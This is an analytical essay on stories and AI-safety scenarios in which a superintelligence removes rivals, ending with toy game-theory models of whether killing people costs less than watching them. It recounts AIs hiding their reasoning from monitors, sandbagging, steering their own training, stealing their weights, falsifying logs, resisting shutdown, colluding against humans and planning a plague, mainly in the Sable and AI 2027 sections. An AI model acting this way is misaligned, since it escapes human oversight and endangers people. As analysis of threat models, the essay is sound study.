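The AI's reasoning holds only if no rival would look after people as well as it does, and it's a poor judge of that. Its first attempt to repair the climate goes wrong, and people die in the storms and heatwaves that follow. One of the projects it deleted might have done better, but nobody can find out now.

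It doesn't need to kill any researchers, though, because it can reach into every laboratory's computers and delete the rival there.

Centuries later, the AI creates a serious rival. Humanity has met an alien species that the AI wants to exterminate but doesn't understand well enough to defeat. It therefore plants a new intelligence, the Other, in the aliens' computers with only two goals: to learn everything about the aliens and to come back. More instructions would make the Other safer but would bias it towards its creator's way of thinking, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. The Other adds copies of alien minds to its own and acquires their wish to survive. It guesses why its creator wants the knowledge and leads the aliens in a century-long war, during which every killswitch fails. The Other fights to put the aliens in a position to negotiate, and eventually it offers peace.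 The two machines later merge.

The AI's treatment of rivals depends on how far ahead of them it is. On Earth, when its lead is small, it deletes them. Millions of years later, when it runs the galaxy, it lets newly built minds choose between joining it and living independently, because none of them could catch up. When it sees signs of distant intelligences that may be far more advanced, it makes a new universe and leaves with everyone who wants to follow. Its values soften over the same period, but its lead alone can explain all three decisions.

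In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), the programmer Harold Finch built a system called the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 2001, to find terrorists in surveillance data. At the end of the third season, a private company starts running a second system, Samaritan, which the company's director wants to govern people. Samaritan then hunts the Machine and the small group that works with it. The Machine hides in the power grid, while Finch's group live under false identities that Samaritan overlooks because a member of the group has rigged its servers.

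Before Samaritan goes live, the Machine has a chance to make a preventive strike. It sends Finch's group to a congressman whose support will give Samaritan access to government surveillance feeds, and they realise that it seems to want him dead. Finch refuses to kill him. Samaritan goes on to kill a great many people, which makes the refusal look like a mistake. But the writers chose that outcome, and Finch had to decide without knowing it.

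Near the end, Finch releases a virus that cripples both systems, and a copy of the Machine defeats Samaritan's last copy aboard a satellite. In earlier simulations of a fight between them, the Machine had lost every time.

### Joining forces

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus almost immediately detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. Each government built its machine to deter the other side, but the machines cooperate instead of fighting. They demand a communications link, start with simple arithmetic and soon share a language that no human can follow. When the governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other's country, and people restore the link too late to save one of the targets. The joined system then takes over the world to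 prevent war.

Step 3 of the builder argument fails here because the two machines have nearly the same goal. Destroying each other would have meant the war their makers wanted them to prevent. Bargaining theory studies when rivals make deals instead of fighting, so it bears on whether machines with less in common would also settle.

The settlement is bad for humans, since each machine was the only thing strong enough to check the other. Scott and Yampolskiy quote a warning that unexpected interactions between competing systems could escalate into a "flash war", but the danger in this film comes from two systems cooperating. The joined system also guards against the people who understand it. It has Soviet agents shoot Guardian's designer and keeps Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, under constant surveillance.

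AM, the torturer in Ellison's story, also formed from a merger of rivals: the American, Soviet and Chinese computers that were fighting the Third World War. It attacks all of humanity with the strategies the countries had used on one another. It is the cruellest machine in this group, even though it has no rival left and no prospect of one.

David Pulver's *GURPS Reign of Steel* (1997) is a role-playing game setting that follows an alliance of machines after its victory. In 2031 a supercomputer in Manila becomes self-aware, calls itself Overmind and concludes that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years. To survive, it decides to speed up and guide the destruction. It wakes a dozen more AIs to help, rather than fearing them. Engineered plagues and then open war reduce the human population to about 40 million by 2037.

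The allies then disagree about whether to exterminate or enslave the survivors, and about how to use the world's resources. To avoid a war over this, they divide the Earth, its orbit and the Moon into 18 zones, create six more AIs to run disputed territory, and ban the creation of any others. The ban applies the builder argument to the machines themselves, since each can build an AI that could become a rival. Tokyo's AI secretly builds four lesser ones anyway. They rebel, and it has to hide them from its neighbours because they're proof that it broke the agreement.

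The machines' conflicts help people a little. Between 2037 and 2047 the population falls from 40 million to 31 million, a much slower decline than before, partly because the AIs are busy with one another. Some also help human resistance groups against rival AIs. An AI called Tranquillity, which resisted Overmind and survived a nuclear attack, plans to side with humanity after seeing how badly the others treat the AI that runs the Moon. Most of this help depends on the rivalry, so a lasting peace between the machines might be the worst outcome for the surviving humans.

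| Machine | Does the rival exist yet? | What are humans to it? | Does it hide? | What kind of goal does it have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earworm | No | Targets, because they could build a rival | Only until it has won | Literal-minded |
| Samaritan | Yes | Targets if they help the Machine or threaten order | Yes, from the public | Protective, as its supporters see it |
| Marnoch's AI | Some do and others are nearly finished | Mostly bystanders | Yes, for centuries | Protective |
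| Colossus and Guardian | Yes | Hostages | No | Protective, but literal-minded |
| AM | Only before the merger | Targets | Not from its victims | Malicious |
| *Reign of Steel* | Allies later become rivals | Targets, slaves or tools | At first | Survival, then a mixture |

In these stories, whether an AI hides has little to do with whether it is malicious. Marnoch's AI means well but hides for centuries, while AM torments its victims openly. Colossus can reveal itself because it already controls the missiles, but a program that its makers could still delete has good reason to hide.

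What happens to the humans depends more on whether the rival exists yet. Earworm has no rival to attack, so it has to act on the people who might build one. Similarly, the congressman in *Person of Interest* is in danger because Samaritan isn't running yet. Once a rival is running, a machine can attack it directly, and people matter mainly as helpers or hostages.

### Why writers add a second AI

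A believable fight between humans and a superintelligence is hard to write. In *Transcendence* (2014), people defeat an uploaded scientist with a virus based on his own source code. Claire Evans objected in Vice that such an intelligence would have rearranged its programming long before then.

A second AI lets the writer give the first an opponent of roughly equal strength. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), for example, another AI finally defeats the hostile one. A second AI also gives the human characters something useful to do, because a machine in hiding needs people to carry equipment, tell lies and break into buildings. It makes the conflict visible too, since two machines at war leave damage and each has a reason to expose the other.

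Human allies also have to decide which machine to believe. In a 1981 episode of the BBC series *Blake's 7*, the crew's computer warns them that an android threatens all human life and that they must destroy it. A real crew would have to wonder whether the computer was only trying to get rid of a competitor.

Most of the plot of *Person of Interest* depends on the Machine. Without it, Samaritan would go live, the few people able to object would disappear, and hardly anyone would know Samaritan existed.

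A writer who wants an evenly matched contest also has to assume that the two machines develop at about the same time, whether or not the story gives a reason for it. Earworm goes from a filter to a superintelligence in just over 28 hours, so a rival laboratory would have to be within about a day of it to compete. If real systems improved over months or years, several could stay close to each other, which would make a contest more plausible.

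People who know the danger mainly from these plots may therefore expect a visible struggle and help from a friendly machine. In Earworm's world and in the early part of Marnoch's, almost the only outward sign that a machine has beaten its competitors would be that AI research seems to stall, as some researchers lose interest and others conclude that the goal is impossible. This would look much like past "AI winters", when funding and interest fell for ordinary reasons, so a real lull would be almost no evidence either way about a hidden machine.

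Scott doesn't need a contest because his video starts after the defeat and lasts only six minutes. According to TV Tropes, Earworm made the video within the story and doesn't mind people knowing what it did, because it's sure they won't act. A longer story without an opponent has to get its suspense from how the machine wins, which AI safety researchers have tried in a scenario about a system called Sable.

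## Scenarios written by AI safety researchers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Part II of the book is a fictional scenario that shows one way this could happen, with an AI called Sable.

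Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a story can tie their abstract arguments together, and that some people find the danger more real once they have pictured a particular path to ruin. They don't offer their story as a forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), by contrast, aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027*, which they compare to the war games in which the US military plays out a conflict over Taiwan. Anyone who writes a month-by-month account has to fill gaps that an abstract argument can skip.

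The *AI 2027* team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a rougher scenario in 2021. The team says he got many things wrong in it but anticipated US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

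### Sable and its competitors

A company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, an AI with a long-term memory. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on, and it reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English. Galvanic tests it overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, by giving it unsolved math problems. In sixteen hours it produces over a trillion of these lists. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the book at length, includes the estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think that many words.

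According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable uses only about 13,000 of its parallel trains of thought for the mathematics and the rest to learn and to improve its own thinking. After an hour, its reasoning has changed into a form that Galvanic's monitoring systems can't reliably read, so the safeguards against thoughts of escape stop working. Sable concludes that it could do more if it were free.

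Sable has no direct internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day by strengthening whatever thinking led to its answers. So while solving the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its future copies to have, and the training strengthens those too. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention.

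Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights, an eight-terabyte file of the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and get 2,000 GPUs on which a copy can run unmonitored.

Sable now wants to make itself smarter, but more training might change its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Meanwhile, Galvanic is preparing Sable-mini by distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a large one. Sable breaks into Galvanic's systems, replaces Sable-mini's finished weights with ones it designed, and alters the logs to hide the change.

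Sable's plan is a response to a successor model, and it helps Sable in two ways. It replaces an ordinary Sable-mini, which millions of people would have used and which might have had slightly different goals, with a version that works for Sable. The public release of that version also lets Sable study and influence almost anyone. The plan requires Sable to trust a design for Sable-mini when it trusts no design for a better Sable. Presumably it accepts the risk because it could outwit a less capable model that went wrong.

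For two months, the copies of Sable-mini earn and steal money, befriend lonely people and look for ways into biological laboratories. After another three months, Sable's main worry is that another company will build a competing AI. It corrupts rival companies' training runs, stirs up scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chip manufacturing. No one dies, and the victims could easily mistake the sabotage for the ordinary setbacks of research. But Sable can't reach some military laboratories, because they keep their computers off all outside networks.

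Sable therefore looks for a way to weaken human control over the world without losing the power stations and factories it still depends on. It wants a plague that lets it choose whom to save, since one that killed everyone would be useless to it.

Sable builds a version of itself that is smarter about biomedicine but impaired in other ways so that it follows orders, and has it design a virus. The infection feels like a mild cold, and about a month later it causes twelve kinds of cancer. Sable-mini can propose a cure for a single patient after analyzing that person's genome for an hour, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it, which would leave none for training a rival, even in military laboratories.

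After six months, a tenth of humanity is dead. The death rate is especially high among AI researchers, many of whom were at a conference in San Francisco when the virus began to spread. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and humanoid robots take over the jobs of people who died.

Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings. It can now improve itself without losing its goals, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people on purpose, but they say people might instead die as a side effect, for example when waste heat from its power plants boils the oceans.

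Sable is not yet a superintelligence when it sabotages its competitors and releases the virus. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) likens it at this stage to a moderately gifted human genius who can make copies of itself and work around the clock. No other AI has attacked Sable, so the sabotage is preventive, driven by fear of rivals. That fear is also part of the reason for the plague, but it explains much less of the ending. By then Sable wants the planet for its matter and energy, and people are in roughly the position of Hawking's ants. A reader could therefore doubt either the rivalry or the ending and still take the other seriously.

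No other AI in the story is Sable's equal. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ChatGPT and the Go program AlphaGo each had almost no competition when they appeared. They also argue that small differences can have large effects, comparing a nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron produces 0.98 new ones with one in which it produces 1.02. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the first is down to about 130 after a hundred generations and the second has passed 7,000. Their best guess is that AI has a similar threshold and that one system will cross it first. They admit that a story with several factions of AIs would have been harder to write, and they doubt it would have ended differently for humans.

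Other companies caught up with ChatGPT, which weakens it as an example. Sable starts acting against its competitors in earnest about five months after Sable-mini's release, and the plot depends on its lead lasting that long. The lead lasts mainly because of a fictional technique that makes Sable smarter when it runs on more machines. If several companies had that technique, several AIs might sabotage one another, and one might warn people about the others.

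AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, removed that technique when it retold the story in a 40-minute video. Its Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of a current language model. It reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and retrains its own weights instead of steering Galvanic's training. The producers also dropped Sable's long-term memory, its use of other versions of itself such as Sable-mini, and the repeated waves of the pandemic. Some cuts were made to save time, while others were meant to show that a risky situation may not need any breakthrough in how AI systems are built. 80,000 Hours' accompanying page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists research on real systems that relates to several parts of the plot, such as models that resist shutdown or notice that they are in a test, and links to critics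 of the book.

A story with fewer invented technologies is easier to believe, but these changes make some of Sable's problems harder. People can read reasoning that is written in words, at least when the words accurately reflect what the model is doing. Separate copies have to stay loyal to one another. The book's Sable refused to retrain itself for fear of changing its goals, so a Sable that does retrain itself has either solved that problem or decided to accept the risk.

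### Stories with a second AI

A piece of online fan fiction gives Sable a rival called Able, made by Apex Innovations, a company that is always slightly behind Galvanic. Apex hears rumours that Galvanic will run Sable on its whole cluster over a weekend. Fearing for its funding, Apex skips three months of safety work and runs Able for 48 hours on 180,000 GPUs. An executive also tells Able to search the latest news and leaks for a competitive advantage. The leaks include details of Sable, and Able identifies it as a threat before the two have any contact.

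Able breaks into Galvanic's network and finds that Sable is hesitating to build a successor it might not be able to control. Able feeds Sable false error logs that seem to prove every successor will fail. Sable notices the intrusion, gives up on open competition and hides inside Able's growing network.

Able ends poverty and disease, but it forbids people to build anything that could compete with it and quietly disables their AI projects and chip factories. When Galvanic's engineers prepare a new, stronger Sable, Able cuts the power and puts the engineers into suspended animation. Then it does the same to people who protest. Finally, it detects two expanding alien superintelligences, decides it needs all the Sun's energy to keep up with them, and freezes all life on Earth, intending to revive it later.

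One reader invented the story, and it has little weight as evidence. It is a useful illustration because Able is fond of living things and still treats people in line with the builder argument, except that it does not kill them. It treats them more harshly each time a new competitor appears.

In *AI 2027*, the competitors make a deal. An American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that secretly works against its makers. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this, but a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5. It can't settle which of its many conflicting drives are its real goals, so it gives Agent-5 the single purpose of making the world safe for Agent-4, which includes removing potential threats.

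By 2028, Agent-5 advises most of the American government. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries respond by giving their AIs control of factories and armies. The AIs then propose peace, under which they will design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both.

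Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the goals of its two designers, though the governments believe it will serve both countries. It has no rival, and it waits while people grow to trust it and fills much of the planet with factories and solar panels. In 2030, when people are in the way, it turns on humanity. The race between the two countries gave the AIs their power, but the final motive is again space and resources.

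AI 2027 also explains how two AIs that distrust each other might carry out such a deal. Each side replaces its own AI with Consensus-1 in stages, while the other watches. Cheating becomes a worse option as the replacement proceeds. A side that cheats when it is 30 per cent complete has to fight all of the other's machines and also the 30 per cent of its own that already run Consensus-1.

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that the AIs would get that far. The weaker one would have to check that the stronger one had not hidden anything in the design of Consensus-1, which is difficult for the same reason that people struggle to check Agent-5. Merging two sets of values may also be very hard, because an AI's values are spread through its whole network and nobody knows how to extract them. Replacement in stages protects each AI if the other backs out, but it does not protect an AI that has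 misunderstood the agreement.

Gatlen suggests a cruder bargain. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40 per cent of the time and the Chinese AI 10 per cent. They could instead draw lots, with an 80 per cent chance of survival for Agent-5 and 20 per cent for its rival, which doubles each AI's chance of surviving. But the loser would then have to delete itself, and no stronger party exists to make it do so.

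A later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, comes from a researcher who worked with the *AI 2027* team. In it, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, and its AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies itself with the Chinese AI, and later offers itself to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. The two allies estimate only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world and expect to fall behind as America uses its larger supply of chips, so they threaten war and open negotiations with Elara-3, an American AI that, unlike Agent-4, serves its makers.

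The three AIs agree to divide the universe beyond Earth. The Chinese AI gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The two misaligned AIs get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill and they don't. Humanity survives but loses the other three quarters.

Unlike in *AI 2027*, one party to the negotiations represents people. This difference shouldn't be credited to competition, because the scenario also assumes that alignment is somewhat easier and that the American government is more competent. Either change might have saved humanity without any extra companies.

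The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, had earlier written a story about a bargain between machines that never meet. In "The Demiurge's Older Brother" (2017), a superintelligence is about to spread into space when it considers that an older one may have done so already.

1. An older superintelligence may exist, and it could probably destroy me.
2. It can't be sure that it is the oldest, so it has the same worry about something stronger.
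3. Both of us would be safer if the strong spared the weak.
4. Each of us can work out that the other would see this, without exchanging a message.
5. So I will spare those weaker than me, and I expect anyone stronger who reasons in the same way to spare me.

Researchers call this kind of arrangement acausal trade, because each party acts on a prediction of the other and neither can influence the other directly. Step 4 is demanding because the older machine must be able to tell a newcomer that would keep the rule from one that would break it later. Otherwise, it has no reason to treat them differently. A machine confident that it is the oldest gains nothing from the bargain.

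A species that has not yet built a superintelligence also has nothing to offer, unless the rule counts what it might build later. If the rule does, the species' ability to build AI becomes a reason to leave it alone, whereas under the builder argument that ability is a reason to destroy it.

### Detail and probability

A detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one, although every added event makes it less likely. Suppose a scenario requires five events, each with an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten such events it is about 11 per cent. The story of Sable has many more than ten, and few of them look even 80 per cent likely.

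In If Anyone Builds It's *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even plausible choices soon make any particular path very unlikely. They reply that many paths lead to the same outcome, which is also why the book often lists several ways for Sable to get what it needs. In chess, nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. They call predicting the moves a "hard call" and predicting the result an "easy call".

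The reply that the AI has other routes works for some steps. Sable can steal its own weights through corporate spies, by hacking, or by hiding them in a legitimate file transfer. If each method had an independent 50 per cent chance of working, at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. But all three fail if Galvanic has already noticed that something is wrong. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it hasn't, the overall chance of success falls to 70 per cent. Adding routes doesn't make an assumption they all share more likely to hold, and the book's routes all assume that the AI is misaligned, goes undetected for long enough and is far enough ahead.

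The chess comparison has a similar weakness. People are sure Stockfish will win because it has played a huge number of games under fixed rules, but no AI has yet been in the kind of conflict the scenario describes. Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves that their case has to rest on the arguments in Part I of the book.

Yudkowsky and Soares also shaped their story about Sable to be believable. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version because a sudden leap to superintelligence would have felt less plausible, even though they think it could happen. This is reasonable for writers, but it means that how convincing the story feels is a poor guide to how likely it is. The same is true of stories in which everything goes well. Yudkowsky and Soares invite sceptics to write one in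 equal detail, but each added detail would make that story less likely too.

One remedy is to write more than one story. *AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the company slows down and humans stay in control. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* has five scenarios, each with two endings, that vary how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates. Readers can compare the ten endings to see which assumptions change the result, but they can't learn from them how likely each ending is.

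In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the national-security site Lawfare, the journalist Kraus (2025) points out that the Sable story leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen in the world before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

Kraus finds the story's world strangely passive. There is no meaningful regulation of AI, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He thinks job losses, scams and smaller disasters could alarm the public long before an AI like Sable existed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity responds badly to shocks, but Kraus thinks it would take another book to establish that. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from If Anyone Builds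 It, they grant that governments could use extra time to screen orders for synthetic DNA or make the internet more secure.

Kraus also says that Galvanic does no real safety testing, which is a little harsh. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that the company uses AI supervisors and honeypots, which are fake chances to misbehave. They included these precautions so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies.

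The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* features a careless AI company called Galvanic. The book's online supplement *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls this carelessness, and that of humanity at large, one of the weakest points in the story, because Galvanic could have stopped at the first warning signs. It argues, however, that real companies are no more careful, and that the most reckless one matters most, since three responsible companies can't prevent a fourth from building a superintelligence.

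Whether the fourth company's AI would then win depends partly on the competition. Kraus points out that people could stop a real Sable at any of the obstacles it meets in the plot, by guarding the weights better, securing biological laboratories or having cheaper AI models watch the powerful ones. He adds that billions of highly capable AI agents may be at work by the time a full superintelligence appears, and that many of them might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another and leave humans out, as the two AIs do in *AI 2027*. Kraus replies that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent that. His second question is therefore hard to answer before his first.

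## Whether the argument for striking first holds

Sable's fear of a second AI also appears in a nonfiction essay by Soares, one of the two people who invented Sable. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) asks what an AI that was truly indifferent to people would do with them. Most of his answer is about resources, but he adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a match for the first even if the people themselves might not be. He thinks the first machine would find it easier to take people apart than to protect everything it owns from whatever they build next.

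In a footnote he considers surveillance instead, but objects that it would leave "clever antagonists at your rear." The machine would have to notice and shut down every attempt to build a competitor, while the builders did their best to fool it.

This is the clearest non-fictional version of the builder argument. In Soares's example, the species has just built a superintelligence, so we know it can. The claim that killing the species is easier than watching it is doubtful, and Soares gives no figures for it.

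Soares's resource argument doesn't depend on what people can build. Living things contain energy, and an AI could burn them to finish its other projects sooner. Soares recalls, without having checked for years, that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. On that figure, burning everything alive would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. The Sun would supply far more, and an AI that surrounded it with solar collectors would freeze the Earth even if it never attacked anyone. Space holds far more energy than life on Earth does, but Soares argues that the AI would harvest both, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect.

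Soares says the two arguments make the outcome "overdetermined", meaning that either would be enough. But both assume that the AI places no value on people and can kill them without losing or risking much, so an error in either assumption would weaken both arguments.

### Omohundro's robot and Bostrom's singleton

Both arguments go back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called drives.

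Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so this one has a reason to stop anybody from unplugging it. If it predicts that its roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. More computers and money would also be useful to it, so it has a reason to break into other machines and rob banks. Taking resources early would also help it by keeping them from everyone else.

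The roboticist is a direct threat to the chess robot because they can unplug it. The people in Soares's argument are a more remote threat, because they would first have to build another AI that competed for the machine's resources. A second chess robot would threaten the first only if they competed for computers, money or opponents.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people file tax returns without one. He restated the idea as a claim about instrumental goals and included remote threats. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. It might cooperate with people for years, then turn on them once it expected that destroying them would let it calculate more digits.

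Bostrom cautioned that if an AI can't be sure that no other powerful superintelligence exists, its reasons for acting become mixed up with questions of strategy that nobody yet fully understood. The builder argument is entirely about rivals, so it falls in the area where Bostrom was least sure of his own reasoning.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) also suggests that whoever gained a decisive advantage in AI could use it to prevent others from catching up, especially in technologies relevant to their own security. But a superintelligent singleton might do this almost invisibly, by enforcing a few background rules and otherwise leaving its inhabitants alone. An AI that wants no rivals therefore has a reason to control what people build. Whether it also has a reason to kill them depends on how much effort and risk the alternatives would involve.

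### When killing costs less than watching

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the machine has 100 units of resources and would lose 50 of them if people built a rival. If it ignores people, there is a 5 per cent chance that they build one, so its expected loss is 2.5 units. Watching them uses 0.5 units and reduces the chance to 0.5 per cent, which brings the total expected loss to 0.75 units. Killing them uses 1 unit and removes the chance.

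| Choice | Cost of acting | Chance of a rival | Expected loss to a rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore people | 0 | 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Watch them | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Kill them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine loses least by watching. Killing would become the better choice if the loss from it fell below 0.75, for example to 0.2. The machine could be right to fear what people might build and still have no reason to kill them. Raising the first chance from 5 to 50 per cent would make ignoring people a much worse choice, but it wouldn't change the choice between watching and killing.

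The table also assumes that the killing works. Suppose killing carries a loss of 0.2, but a failed attack would start a fight in which the machine loses 50. A 2 per cent chance of failure adds 1 to the expected loss from killing, which again makes killing worse than watching. A chance of just over 1.1 per cent would be enough.

Over a long enough period, killing people takes fewer resources than guarding them, because killing happens once and guarding has to continue for as long as people exist. If guarding took 0.75 units of resources every century and killing took 1 unit, guarding would have used more before the end of the second century. But a machine that was spreading through space would also be gaining resources, so the same guards would take up a smaller and smaller share of what it had.

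One commenter under Soares's essay thought the guards would take few resources from the start. Several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use little compared with the energy that keeps the human alive, and they would only be copies of the security that the machine's own society needed anyway. This seems a good answer to Soares's footnote if the machine is already far ahead, but a machine that had just escaped from a laboratory would have no police to spare.

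Another commenter suggested that the machine could more easily destroy humanity's technology than its people, since eight billion people without technology would not build a superintelligence any time soon. As the commenter admitted, most people rely on global supply chains to stay alive, so this might be about as deadly for the majority.

People could also make watching easier by helping with it. Suppose they opened every data centre and chip factory to the machine's inspectors, which cut the burden of watching to 0.1 and the chance of a rival to 0.1 per cent. The total would be 0.15, below the 0.2 that made killing attractive. The machine would then have a selfish reason to keep the arrangement, at least until it found an even easier way to kill.

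### Whether people are the likeliest source of a rival

Another objection in the same discussion is that a superintelligence has more to fear from the AIs it builds itself than from those humans build. It would be a much better builder than humanity, so its next creation would be more likely to be able to hurt it, and it would have to make sure that this creation shared its goals. Another participant replied that the superintelligence could face both problems at once. The objector answered that human-built AI would remain a threat only if intelligence has a ceiling a little above human level, because otherwise the superintelligence would keep pulling ahead.

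Suppose the machine's abilities, by whatever measure, double every three months, and people need two years to build a second superintelligence. By then the first has doubled eight times and is 256 times as capable. The second might be able to do it only 1 unit of harm instead of 50. The expected loss from ignoring people would then be 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, less than the 0.2 from killing them or the 0.5 from watching them. If progress had stopped soon after the first machine appeared, the second would be nearly its equal and the original figures would apply.

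A lead of that size would probably also make killing people easier, so the conclusion depends on which falls faster, the difficulty of killing them or the danger from a late rival. The builder argument is most persuasive for an AI that can kill people easily but could still be threatened by the next AI they build. Sable is in that position when it releases its virus. The objector similarly accepted that human-built rivals could matter during the transition to superintelligence, but not once very powerful AIs were firmly in charge.

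An AI in the transition may also misjudge its own strength. Another commenter noted that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity might lack the means. The survivors would presumably guard their data centres better, which would make an attack harder for the next AI.

### One AI or many

Soares writes about "the AI" as if only one mattered. A commenter thought this unlikely and said that the argument fails without it. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the point with Yudkowsky in 2008, holds that a society of intelligent beings will almost always be more powerful than any single member. He thinks law, markets that reward cooperation, and the opinion of peers are the best protection against a dangerous newcomer, much as they are against a dangerous person. Yudkowsky instead expected an AI that improved itself to become more powerful than all of society.

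They disagree mainly about speed. One participant in the thread, who sided more with Yudkowsky, guessed that AI would take a little over three years to go from doing 20 per cent of AI research to doing all of it, and about six more months to approach the limits of what large computers can do. Even he thought it plausible, though at most 80 per cent likely, that several groups would still be competing at the end.

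With several AIs, it's less clear which would accept the losses from killing humanity. Suppose ten AIs hold 10 each, and a new human-built rival would take half of what each has. At a 5 per cent chance, each expects to lose 0.25. Together they expect to lose 2.5, as the single machine did, but an AI that killed humanity alone would give up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.25. The ten would have to share that loss of 1, and each would prefer the others to bear it. Killing humanity would also leave each AI with nine rivals, any of which could build more.

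This protects people only if the AIs fail to cooperate. Several commenters expected the AIs to cooperate, divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations, as in *AI 2027*. The participant who had guessed at the speeds compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another while they conquered everybody else. Others replied that coordination is hard for AIs for the same reasons it is hard for people, and that people with good AI tools might have something to trade.

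Competition could also kill people for reasons unrelated to what they might build. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote the longest reply to Soares, considers a conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. Growing a few days faster can matter enormously to one side in a war if those days decide who gets most of the resources, even though it hardly matters to a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it. A side in that position might strip the Earth without giving its inhabitants much thought.

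### Two AIs that can attack each other

Suppose two equally strong AIs each hold 50 units of resources. A war would destroy 30 of the 100 units, leaving 70 for the winner and nothing for the loser. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 35 units on average. If only one attacks, its first-strike advantage gives it a better than even chance of winning.

When the first striker wins 80 per cent of the time, striking first is worth 0.8 × 70 = 56, more than the 50 from peace. The side that waits expects only 14 and would do better to strike too. Each AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and expect 35 each, though both would have preferred peace.

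At 70 per cent, striking first is worth 49, slightly less than peace, so two AIs that trust each other can both hold back. Let q be the chance, in one AI's estimation, that the other is about to attack. Then

holding back is worth 50(1 − q) + 21q, and striking is worth 49(1 − q) + 35q.

Compared with striking first, an AI that holds back gains 1 if its neighbour is peaceful and loses 14 if it isn't. If q is the chance that the neighbour isn't peaceful, holding back is better when 1 − q is greater than 14q, or when q is below 1 in 15. The AI therefore has to be about 93 per cent sure that its neighbour is peaceful.

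| First striker wins | Striking a peaceful rival | Being struck | Chance of attack at which peace fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | 14 | Any |
| 70% | 49 | 21 | 1 in 15 |
| 60% | 42 | 28 | 8 in 15 |

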